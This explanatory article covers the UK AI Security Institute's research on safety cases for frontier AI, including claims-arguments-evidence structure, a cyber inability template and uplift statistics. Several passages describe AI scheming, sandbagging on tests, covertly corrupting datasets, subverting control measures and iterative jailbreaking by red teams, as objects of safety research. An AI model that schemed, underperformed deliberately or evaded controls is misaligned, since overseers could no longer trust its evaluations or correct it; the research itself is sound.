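# The UK AI Security Institute's work on safety cases for frontier AI

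## What a safety case is and why it was proposed for AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and studies how to keep them from causing serious harm. Since August 2024 it has also researched safety cases, which are documents that nuclear operators, railways and defence contractors have long written to explain why a plant, train or weapon is safe enough to use. AISI and its partners have tried to work out what a safety case for an AI system would have to contain.

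The institute uses the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in a given application and environment. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a set of test reports is not a safety case without an argument for why the tests are sufficient. A checklist of good practice is not one either, since a developer can complete it and still release a dangerous system. The developer must argue that the system itself is safe, and the system counts as unsafe until they have done so. The argument applies only to the stated setting, which for an AI model includes who can use it and how.

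Developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport once showed that a product was safe by showing that it followed set design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases developed in response. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s, and the idea of organising that argument into claims and evidence to the 1990s. Safety cases have since spread to defence, aerospace, software and autonomous vehicles. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses a facility.

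Usually the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or a regulator makes the decision. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of ASEMS, the Ministry of Defence's online guidance for its projects, describes a more elaborate process. A contractor often drafts the case. A project safety committee reviews the report that summarises it, together with an independent auditor if the project has one. An official with delegated responsibility for safety then authorises the report and so accepts the risk. Staff are supposed to keep trying to refute the case for as long as the system is in service. If the case concludes that the system is not safe enough, the person responsible for operating it must decide whether to use it anyway.

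Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Critics have warned that safety cases can give false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and a reviewer may not notice that a case is inadequate. Bloomfield and Rushby also worry about confirmation bias, since the people building a case are looking for reasons to support their own system. The method's reputation therefore rests more on professional judgement than on measured results, as it did before anyone applied it to AI.

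### Claims, arguments and evidence

The cyber template that the institute co-wrote in 2024 uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which the British firm Adelard developed. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. Evidence is a record, such as a reliability report, and an argument is an explanation of why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim above it.

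Suppose a village hall wants to lend out a stepladder. The top-level claim, which the whole case sets out to establish, is "this stepladder is safe for an adult to use indoors". Nobody can test that directly, so the caretaker splits it (a step called decomposition) into two sub-claims: the frame will not break under an adult, and the feet will not slip on the hall floor. These do not prove the top-level claim on their own, because the ladder might hurt someone in another way. The decomposition is valid only if breaking and slipping are the only dangers, so the caretaker needs to add that statement as a side-claim.

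Once the side-claim is written down, the logic is simple. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends using only two rules of inference. The first joins the sub-claims with "and", giving "the frame holds and the feet grip". The second, modus ponens, infers "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". Here the side-claim is "if the frame holds and the feet grip, then the ladder is safe". Any remaining doubt is now about an explicit statement that a reviewer can challenge. This side-claim is false because ladders can also tip sideways, so the caretaker has to add a third sub-claim.

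Splitting a claim by risk also assumes that risks that are acceptable individually do not add up to an unacceptable total, as *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges. For example, if ten independent harms each have a one in a thousand chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is nearly one in a hundred.

The caretaker still has to show that the frame will hold, but cannot observe every adult who will ever climb it. So the caretaker instead claims that the frame held a 150-kilogram sack of sand for an hour, and gives the signed test record as evidence. Replacing the claim in this way is called substitution, which Barrett and colleagues describe as converting "something measured" into "something useful". It needs a side-claim that a resting sack strains the frame at least as much as a climbing person does. In Goemans and colleagues'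 AI equivalent, a developer who wants to claim that a model is poor at finding security holes in software substitutes the claim that the model failed a set of hole-finding tasks. The side-claim is that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world.

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, and the ladder can illustrate each:

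- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself: last week a step cracked under a light user.
- An undermining defeater attacks the quality of the evidence: the scales that weighed the sack were faulty.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence and denies that the claim follows from it: a person stepping down hard puts more force on the step than a resting sack.

After writing down a defeater, the caretaker still has to either show that it is mistaken, perhaps by dropping the sack instead of resting it, or change the ladder or the safety case.

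Evidence can also be genuine and worth very little. Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is to ask how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false. One measure they describe, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true. Say a sound ladder passes the sack test 99% of the time. If an unsound ladder passes 60% of the time, the measure is about 0.25, and a pass means little. If an unsound ladder passes only 5% of the time, it is about 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually advise putting real numbers in, and think that rough judgements of "low" or "high" already help. The same question applies to a model that fails a hacking test: would a dangerous model have failed it too?

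*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists the five kinds of argument step that CAE allows: decomposition, substitution, evidence incorporation (supporting a claim directly with evidence), concretion (making a vague claim more precise) and calculation or proof. The main alternative to CAE is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which the argument is also a tree but there are more types of element, including separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. In GSN, claims are called goals and arguments are called strategies. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read.

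Writers on AI have produced two kinds of unfinished safety case. A safety case template is a general argument structure that a developer fills in for its own system. A safety case sketch is a best guess at the whole argument for a specific, often hypothetical system, including evidence that does not exist yet. AISI expected both to be needed. The guessed details make a sketch less widely applicable than a template, but they give critics something specific to check for flaws.

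### Why researchers proposed safety cases for AI

By early 2024 researchers and lawmakers were asking AI developers for evidence of safety without specifying what would count. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) cites a proposed California bill that would have required a "positive safety determination" but left open how a developer might reach one. Companies were already testing their models for dangerous abilities, but they mostly did not explain how they got from test results to a decision to release. A safety case would put that reasoning in writing.

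A regulator could instead write specific rules, such as a list of tests that every developer must run. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches. Rules are public, easy to check and often cheaper to comply with, but they go out of date, and the regulator has to know in advance which precautions work. Safety cases leave the choice of precautions to the developer, who knows the system best. They think safety cases work better where experts cannot yet specify adequate precautions, companies know far more than the regulator, the stakes are high and few companies are involved. They think most of these conditions probably hold for frontier AI, but rate high risk only as "possible", because experts disagree about it. With safety cases, approval depends on a reviewer's judgement, so a weak case may get through. A regulator that relies on companies for its knowledge of safety practice may also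 build up less expertise of its own.

AI also differs from a bridge or a reactor because a released model can become more capable without anyone rebuilding it, as users find better prompts and connect it to other software. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case allows for a year of such gains, along with some further training. Once the model's capabilities exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

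What could a developer actually argue? Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types.

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards. The usual support is that the system fails tasks chosen to be easier than causing the harm, after its developers have trained it to do its best on them.
- Control: the system might be capable of causing a catastrophe if left unrestricted, but existing measures, such as monitoring or limits on its internet access, prevent it. Testers look for the best available way around those measures and try to show that it fails.
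- Trustworthiness: the system could cause great harm despite the controls, but it consistently behaves as its developers intend. The developer has to show that this good behaviour will continue in situations that nobody tested.
- Deference: AI advisers judge the system to be safe, and there is good reason to consider those advisers at least as reliable as human decision-makers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the list in this order as AI grows more powerful. An inability argument stops working once a model can do the harmful thing. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues found that developers still relied largely on inability arguments. The later types were far less ready for use. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give and whether they would extend to very powerful systems, and none got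 full marks on all three.

### The institute and the companies' promises

The UK government founded the institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three tasks: testing advanced AI systems, doing safety research and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The institute was not to be a regulator. It would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for a release, and companies would share information with it voluntarily. It can therefore publish a good method for writing safety cases but cannot require companies to write them. Four leading developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give the institute that access, according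 to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stressed weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

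In September 2023, the companies had begun publishing what are now generally called safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company-wide policy on which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them and what protections it will add if it finds them. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded sixteen companies to promise one each. The signatories to these Frontier AI Safety Commitments included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

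*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, committed each company to publish its framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, to explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not. They also promised to report publicly on how they carried this out, and to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, the details that were too sensitive to publish. The commitments were voluntary, and four more companies joined later. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, twelve companies had published a framework by March 2025.

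The commitments did not call for safety cases, but a safety case is one way for a company to show that it has kept them. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must show that the company followed its own policy and also justify the policy, by explaining why a model that stays below the company's thresholds is safe enough to release.

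## The institute's plan of August 2024

Geoffrey Irving joined the institute as a research director in February 2024. He had led a team at Google DeepMind working on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He was best known for debate, a proposal to supervise very capable AI systems by having them argue against each other. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, announced Irving's appointment in a progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute had begun testing companies' models before release, and Hogarth wrote that it now wanted to "look beyond evaluations" to more basic safety research. On 23 August 2024 AISI published *Safety cases at AISI*, Irving's plan for research on safety cases.

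Irving reasoned that the models of 2024 were too weak to pose some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. A developer could rule those risks out with an inability argument alone, but that would not work for a much stronger model. AISI accepted that nobody could yet write a full safety case for such a model. Practice on weaker models would help but would not be enough, because many details would change.

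In the meantime, the institute proposed to write sketches of how particular safety methods might work on stronger models. Each piece of hypothetical evidence in a sketch is also a research task, so the sketches show researchers what to work on before the stronger models arrive. Irving expected many of the lessons to remain useful even if the safety methods changed. He offered no evidence for this, and it is in tension with his warning about how little carries over from weaker models.

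He also expected safety cases to rely partly on failed attacks by red teams, groups of people whose job is to break a system's protections. If a red team fails, the protections may be strong, or the team may have been unskilled or had little reason to try hard. The developer therefore has to argue in the safety case that the red team was capable and well motivated.

### What the institute promised, and to whom

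The institute planned three kinds of work. It would research how to structure safety cases for frontier AI and write sketches of its own. It would advise AI companies, non-profits and research groups and give them a forum to discuss their work. It would also review sketches informally and look for flaws in them. It planned to recruit machine learning researchers first and specialists in the social side of safety later.

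By August 2024 AISI had started work with six partners:

- two frontier AI labs, which it did not name;
- Apollo Research, on tests that use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works;
- Redwood Research, on AI control and the threats it has to stop;
- the Centre for the Governance of AI, on the types of evidence that a safety case can use;
- another unnamed organisation, on automating AI safety work.

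The institute planned to add work on "guaranteed safe AI", whose supporters want mathematical proof that a system meets a safety specification. It would publish the sketches where possible. If a collaboration was too sensitive for that, it would have several parties with different expertise look at the sketch, and would publish any general lessons it could draw. Outsiders could therefore learn the results of the work with the two labs only if the labs or the institute chose to share them.

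Academics could apply to join. In *Our First Year* (November 2024), the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, mentioned a recent open call for collaborators. AISI's *Academic Engagement* listed safety cases as one of three priority areas, alongside safeguards and the science of evaluations. Applicants sent a 500-word proposal, and projects usually lasted four to six months. The institute sometimes offered funding or computing power, and the results were to be public.

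### Detailed guesses and unsettled questions

Irving wanted sketches to go into detail even where the writer had to guess. To assess a developer's claim that its control measures would contain a model that tried to escape, a critic needs to know where the model runs, which measures surround it and what the red team was allowed to do. One of Irving's examples is whether the red team could jailbreak the model iteratively, adjusting its prompts after each failure to get past the safeguards. A measure that stops one attempt may fail after many, so this detail can determine whether the evidence is worth anything.

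Interpretability raises the same problem. A developer could use it only to detect misalignment, meaning goals that differ from the intended ones, or could also use it to remove the misalignment. For detection alone, the developer has to show that the detector is accurate. For removal, the developer must also show that the bad goals are gone and not just hidden from the detector. A general scheme with a box marked "interpretability" would not distinguish between these two uses.

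AISI listed several questions on which researchers strongly disagreed, and treated the disagreement as a reason to start work. One was whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert their controls and safety training. If they might, a developer cannot take good behaviour in a test at face value. Another was whether people can supervise models more capable than themselves with help from other AI systems, as in debate. Researchers had tested this by "sandwiching", in which non-experts supervise a more knowledgeable model with AI help, and experts check the result. Irving called such tests only approximate, because no human expert can check a model that outperforms every human.

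Researchers also disagreed about mathematical proof. Its advocates considered it necessary for adequate safety, but most frontier developers did not use it, and nobody knew whether it could work on models as large as theirs. Others expected AI progress to level off before models became dangerous, which would make the effort premature. Irving answered that nobody could be sure, so someone should prepare in case progress continued.

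The last disagreement was about how much formal structure safety cases need. Notations such as CAE and GSN let a writer lay out an incomplete argument and leave parts of it as ordinary prose. Irving was unsure how much of this structure AI safety cases needed. He thought most of the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever the notation. A diagram can show that a case depends on a model not faking its test results, but not whether that is true. The institute still used CAE in its November 2024 cyber template, which it called a proof of concept.

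The question about supervision was still open two years later. In March 2026 Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*) that current safety techniques would not deliver "a lot of nines", meaning reliability of 99.9% or better. He added that developers would not know with confidence until afterwards whether their plans for keeping control of AI had worked. Later in 2026, after leaving the institute to co-found the alignment research organisation Resolution, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nobody could yet prove, even in a toy setting, that AI-assisted supervision works.

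### A general account from the Centre for the Governance of AI

Irving's statement said little about who would use safety cases. In October 2024 five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the institute's partners, took up that question in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components and illustrate them with an imaginary model:

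- Objectives define "safe enough". In the example, the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year.
- Arguments are the claims that together imply that the developer has met the objectives. Here they form an inability argument: the model stays below a set of capability "red lines".
- Evidence supports those claims. The developer supplies a report on how it identified the risks, the results of consulting experts about the red lines, test results, a report from outside red-teamers and a forecast of how much users might improve the model after release.
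- Scope states when the argument holds. The imaginary model took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, anyone with a free online account can use it, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff.

The objective in this example is far stricter than a developer could measure, because no test of a model can detect a risk of one in ten million per year. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use a vaguer objective, such as "no unacceptable risk", or a stand-in, such as a capability threshold, and to move towards direct estimates of risk as methods improve. A stand-in makes testing manageable, but the developer must still justify the threshold. Methods for doing so, such as asking experts and modelling how an attack might unfold, were still at an early stage.

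The scope of a safety case is also harder to set for AI than for a reactor. People use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so a developer cannot examine each use separately. Buhl and colleagues suggest that future developers may have to write cases for particular applications, and widen the scope only as their methods improve. Companies would have a commercial reason to improve them, since a wider scope means more customers.

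Inside a company, senior managers would use the safety case to decide whether to train or release a model, and staff would keep using it afterwards. For example, if the case assumes that a model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the company should track the actual share after release and revise the case if it falls. The company could also show the case to customers and governments to earn their trust. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the cost of the documentation, but think the underlying risk management should cost little extra for a company that already keeps its Seoul commitments.

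A government could start by requiring companies to submit safety cases without giving the regulator power to block a release. The regulator would learn how the leading companies manage risk, and could seek stronger powers if the cases revealed serious danger. Under a stricter system, companies would have a legal duty to manage risk, and the regulator would use safety cases to judge whether they had met it, either before release or later, when deciding whether a company had been negligent. Buhl and colleagues would combine this with fixed rules. As frontier models became more capable, regulators could turn the best practices from earlier safety cases into rules for new models about as capable as the earlier ones.

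All of this depends on good reviewers, and Buhl and colleagues expect them to be hard to find. An ethics board is more independent than a company's own safety team but has less time and less practical knowledge of the models. A regulator may have to pay unusually high salaries to attract people who understand the models. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a third party could write a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, for the regulator to read alongside the developer's safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York criticise this idea where it appears in other work on AI. They point out that the Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases.

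Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that safety cases for AI mostly defend a finished model by testing it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and firing birds into it is only one step in showing that. Buhl and colleagues are less open to this criticism than most, since they tell developers to start the safety case when they plan a training run and to keep updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but find it brief. The comparison with engines is also limited because, as Buhl and colleagues note, even developers do not understand how frontier models work internally. Developers therefore have fewer design decisions to cite as evidence and must rely more on tests.

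Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases are useful even if nobody can write an adequate one for a very advanced model, because a developer who cannot write the case should not release the model. They therefore recommend that companies promise not to deploy future generations of models until a safety case has passed internal review. But this works only if someone holds the company to its promise. Without a regulator, a company that fails to write a convincing case can lower its standard or abandon safety cases.

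### The scheming paper

Apollo Research, another of the institute's partners, led a paper in November 2024 on the loss-of-control risks that Irving had emphasised, with Tomek Korbak of the institute as a co-author. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) asked how a developer could argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They split the risk into three probabilities to multiply together: that the model can scheme, that it will if it can, and that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. A developer can argue that the first is low because the model cannot do the necessary reasoning (scheming inability). It can argue that the third is low because the model could not do serious harm even without restrictions (harm inability), or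 because control measures would stop it (harm control). Two supporting arguments address the second probability by claiming that tests would expose a scheming model before release and that training is unlikely to produce one. Balesni and colleagues considered the science behind these two too immature for a safety case to rest mainly on them. The three core arguments all assume that the model did not sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in its tests. A developer can look for sandbagging in the reasoning that a model writes out, but Balesni and colleagues thought that if the model could scheme without writing anything down, it would currently be impossible to show that such monitoring works. Their worked example, about an AI agent that might secretly corrupt the datasets it produces inside a company, uses invented test results, and they found no scientific consensus on what real evidence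 would be enough.

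## The cyber inability template of November 2024

In November 2024 the institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a proof-of-concept template for arguing that a model is not good enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. The institute announced it on 14 November in a blog post, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*.

Goemans and colleagues chose hacking because researchers already understood its risks fairly well, and they chose an inability argument because it is the simplest kind. According to UK AISI, feedback on the template had already revealed many specific disagreements.

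The template is a tree of claims about a hypothetical AI system. The developer first splits the overall safety claim by type of risk, then splits cyber risk into specific routes to harm. For each route, the developer picks test tasks, runs the tests and argues that they showed the model's full ability.

### From overall safety to one kind of attack

The objective at the top of the tree is that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues include it only to show where the cyber argument would fit in a full safety case. They keep it qualitative because a number would suggest more rigour than the tests can provide. How much risk is acceptable also depends on the system's benefits, so they leave that decision to someone outside the safety case.

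The developer then splits the objective by risk domain. The example domains are cyber risk, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The side-claim is that the list includes every major domain and that the separate risks do not add up to an unacceptable total. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting it with assessments by third parties, including government authorities, or with a standard hazard analysis.

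From here on, the template covers only the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A real case would have to specify the deployment, such as whether users access the model through the company's servers or download it. A developer cannot withdraw a model once others have copied it, so a case for a downloadable model requires more foresight.

Cyber risk divides into conventional attacks, which use well-understood techniques already in use, and novel attacks, which would use speculative AI capabilities in ways nobody yet knows. For conventional attacks, the developer claims that the system would not uplift attackers in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. Tests can support this claim because the developer can list the known kinds of attack and try them.

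Nobody can test a model on an attack that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks the developer therefore provides three other kinds of evidence:

- monitoring of how people use the system and of cyberattacks in general, with help from government authorities and from centres where companies share information about threats;
- a written procedure for revising the safety case if the monitoring finds a new risk;
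- an emergency procedure for taking the system offline quickly.

Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters here. A novel attack could do its harm before anyone notices and responds, especially if the attackers run their own copy of the model. Developers also have strong incentives not to shut down a product or withdraw it from the market.

The side-claim is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack that matters. Goemans and colleagues ask for no evidence because they consider the two to be opposites, which would make the claim true by logic. But their definitions are not exact opposites, because a technique that criminals already use but defenders do not yet understand fits neither.

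### Risk models and the seven tiers of attacker

The developer next breaks conventional attacks down into risk models, each combining a threat actor, a method and a target. Methods include finding and exploiting security flaws, writing malware and spear phishing (tricking people with personalised messages). Targets range from ordinary "soft" ones to critical national infrastructure, such as energy, water, transport, health and telecommunications systems.

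For the rest of the tree, Goemans and colleagues follow one risk model, in which the AI enables a technical non-expert to find or exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. For example, a data analyst with no security training might break into a water company's network as skilfully as someone with two years in the profession.

These two attackers are on a seven-tier scale. UK AISI graded its own hacking tasks on nearly the same scale, for example in the test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a week after the template.

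| Threat actor | Skill | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | No technical, coding or security expertise | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Technical non-expert | Little or no security knowledge, but some technical skill | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | One to three years of professional experience, or a less skilled hacker for hire | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
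| Cybersecurity practitioner | Three to ten years of experience, with a technical speciality | Up to $1,000 |
| Cybersecurity expert | Deep knowledge of different areas of security, as US AISI and UK AISI define it | Not specified |
| Moderately resourced nation state | Many specialists who cover the whole field | $1 million to $10 million and several months |
| Well-resourced nation state | Specialists in every area, with custom-built systems | $10 million to $1 billion and several years |

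Non-experts and apprentices have the same money and time, so they differ only in skill. Goemans and colleagues define uplift as using the AI to raise a threat actor's ability to that of a higher tier. An AI that makes non-experts much better at hacking, but not as good as apprentices, does not uplift them by this definition.

A developer cannot test every combination of actor, method and target. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to consider at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities that could still cause harm. They reason that if a system cannot help with these, it is unlikely to be dangerous under other risk models.

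The side-claim is that the developer has chosen the right risk models. The evidence would be risk modelling by respected third parties, or an outside check of the developer's own modelling. The defeater is that governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may not know about an important risk model. Working with the national cybersecurity authorities might help.

### Test tasks and baselines

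A developer uses proxy tasks because it cannot ask volunteers to attack a real water company. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits weaknesses in a practice system to find a hidden string of characters, the "flag". Software can mark these automatically by checking whether the solver has found the flag.

There are two suites of tasks. The discovery tasks range in difficulty from finding a known vulnerability from a short description to finding complex new ones that existing tools would miss. The exploitation suite covers attacks on websites and operating systems. Each suite has a threshold score for each tier of attacker. To rule out the example risk model, the developer claims that the AI does not bring a technical non-expert up to the apprentice's threshold on either suite.

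This works only if the tasks and thresholds are adequate, which is the side-claim. The tasks must strongly indicate whether the AI could help a non-expert find vulnerabilities in real infrastructure. The thresholds must mark the scores above which the AI would make a practical difference to an attacker. The developer therefore needs baselines showing how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only internet search.

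The best way to get a baseline is an experiment with real people, but asking experts to estimate the scores is cheaper. Developers can also check how well someone can use the model's test results to forecast its behaviour in untested conditions. None of this fully solves the problem, because volunteers in a study may not have a criminal's motives or constraints. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that an inability case is less credible without reliable data on human uplift.

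A scale of security skill may also miss how well attackers use AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) surveyed 41 people who used AI in a capture-the-flag contest. Those with little hacking experience but a lot of AI experience scored competitively, while those with moderate hacking experience who were new to AI solved few challenges. A developer who recruits non-experts without asking how well they use AI could therefore underestimate what some of them can do.

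Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters for the tasks and thresholds. The first is that evaluators under commercial pressure to release the model may choose tasks it does badly on. Outside validation would help with this. The second is that a total score can hide an important ability. For example, an AI might solve every task involving the software that power stations use but still have a low total because it solved almost nothing else.

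### Running the tests

The developer can run the same tasks in several ways:

- In a fully automated evaluation, an AI agent (a model connected to software tools so that it can take actions) works on the tasks alone.
- In an automated evaluation with human oversight, a person can give the agent hints or adjust its set-up. By varying the help, testers learn how little the agent needs to succeed.
- A human uplift study is a randomised trial that measures how much better people do with the AI.

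A human uplift study most closely matches the risk model, but it is expensive and difficult to do well. Its participants must resemble real attackers in skill and determination. Goemans and colleagues also want automated tests, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that is better at hacking than the attacker is with a chatbot. The side-claim that the chosen set-ups are enough for the risk model rests on expert opinion and outside validation.

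An automated test alone can underestimate how useful an AI model is to attackers. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 penetration testers, who break into systems with permission to find their weaknesses, eight hours to attack a practice network. They matched the testers in pairs by experience and gave one of each pair an AI model. The testers with AI made more valid findings, and more of them got results on the internal parts of the network. The same AI did not gain control of any internal machine when it ran by itself. The trial did not include novices, so the result may apply only to attackers who already know how to hack.

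Goemans and colleagues develop the set-up of testing with human oversight in detail. US AISI and UK AISI describe a real example, in which UK AISI testers returned to tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed alone. In one task, the model had to gain administrator access to a website. It sometimes suggested the right vulnerability but could not exploit it, even after the testers supplied the correct strategy and a code outline.

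The developer can now make the most specific claim in the tree, which is that the system in this set-up did not score higher than the apprentice baseline on this suite. The test results support this claim, along with an independent review or a second analysis to rule out mistakes. A side-claim is that the test did not underestimate the model.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer runs a human uplift study with a suite of 40 vulnerability-finding tasks. With only internet search, non-experts solve 4 tasks on average and apprentices solve 14. Non-experts who also have the AI solve 8.

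The AI has doubled the non-experts' score, but 8 is still well below 14, so the claim holds. If the AI also stays below the threshold on the exploitation suite and in the other set-ups, and all the side-claims hold, the developer can conclude that this risk model is not a concern.

However, 40 tasks are only a small sample of the vulnerabilities that an attacker might look for. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval for small test sets like this. If a group solves a share p of n tasks, the interval runs between the two values of

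(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of similar ones. The results are:

| Group | Tasks solved | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts without AI | 4 of 40 | 10% | 4% to 23% |
| Non-experts with AI | 8 of 40 | 20% | 10% to 35% |
| Apprentices without AI | 14 of 40 | 35% | 22% to 50% |

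The interval for non-experts with AI runs from about 4 tasks to about 14, so the AI could make no difference or could raise non-experts to the level of apprentices. Comparing the groups task by task could reduce this uncertainty, but differences between participants would add to it. With 400 tasks and the same success rates, the interval for non-experts with AI would be 16% to 24% and the apprentices' interval would be 30% to 40%, so they would no longer overlap.

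The usual formula for error bars is especially misleading when a model fails every task, which is the result a developer making an inability argument hopes for. If the model solved none of the 40 tasks, it would give a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval would still allow a true success rate of up to 9%.

More tasks would not help if the testers failed to bring out the AI's full ability. Suppose the non-experts in the study used it through an ordinary chat window. Someone later connects the same model to hacking tools and lets it attempt each task several times, and non-experts using this version solve six more tasks. Their score rises to 14, the same as the apprentices', and the conclusion no longer holds. Yet the most specific claim would still be met, because it requires only that the score is not higher than the baseline. Goemans and colleagues explain elsewhere that the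 AI must not enable an attacker to do as well as one from a higher tier, and by that standard a tie is a failure.

Real tests at the time were often smaller than this. UK AISI's part of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test included only 14 tasks at apprentice level. With ten attempts at each, the model solved five, or 36% (Wilson interval 16% to 61%). Expert reviewers had rated the tasks' difficulty, and only the 15 public tasks had data on human competitors' performance, so the result did not show how the model compared with an actual apprentice. UK AISI also did not test knowledge of critical national infrastructure, the target in the template's example. US AISI and UK AISI warned against treating the results as an indication of whether the model was safe to release.

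### Whether the tests showed the model's full ability

To show that a test did not underestimate the model, the developer has to rule out two causes. One is what Goemans and colleagues call "prosaic" under-elicitation, where the testers apply less effort or skill than could be expected of the attacker in the risk model. The other is deliberate sandbagging by the model. Goemans and colleagues include a side-claim that there is no other important cause, but leave it as an assumption.

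Ordinary under-elicitation can be severe. Google DeepMind had reported a 29% success rate on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking tasks, and another team had reached 72%. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 95% with simple prompts, ordinary tools and up to five attempts at each task.

They used different models from DeepMind's, which accounts for some of the difference. But OpenAI's GPT-4o alone went from solving 26 of 85 tasks in a basic set-up to solving 79 after the improvements. The models may have seen some of the tasks in training, since an agent told to submit answers without solving the tasks got nine right. Even so, most of the improvement probably came from better elicitation.

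Other evaluations have had the same problem. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), Palisade Research noted that later work had shown that many earlier tests underestimated models' capabilities, and proposed that teams compete to get the best performance out of a model.

Testers may also stop a model too early. In 2026 AISI reported that agents solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. In a suite of 40 tasks, 8% is about three tasks, or half the margin in the invented example. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's study with the company Irregular, also concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

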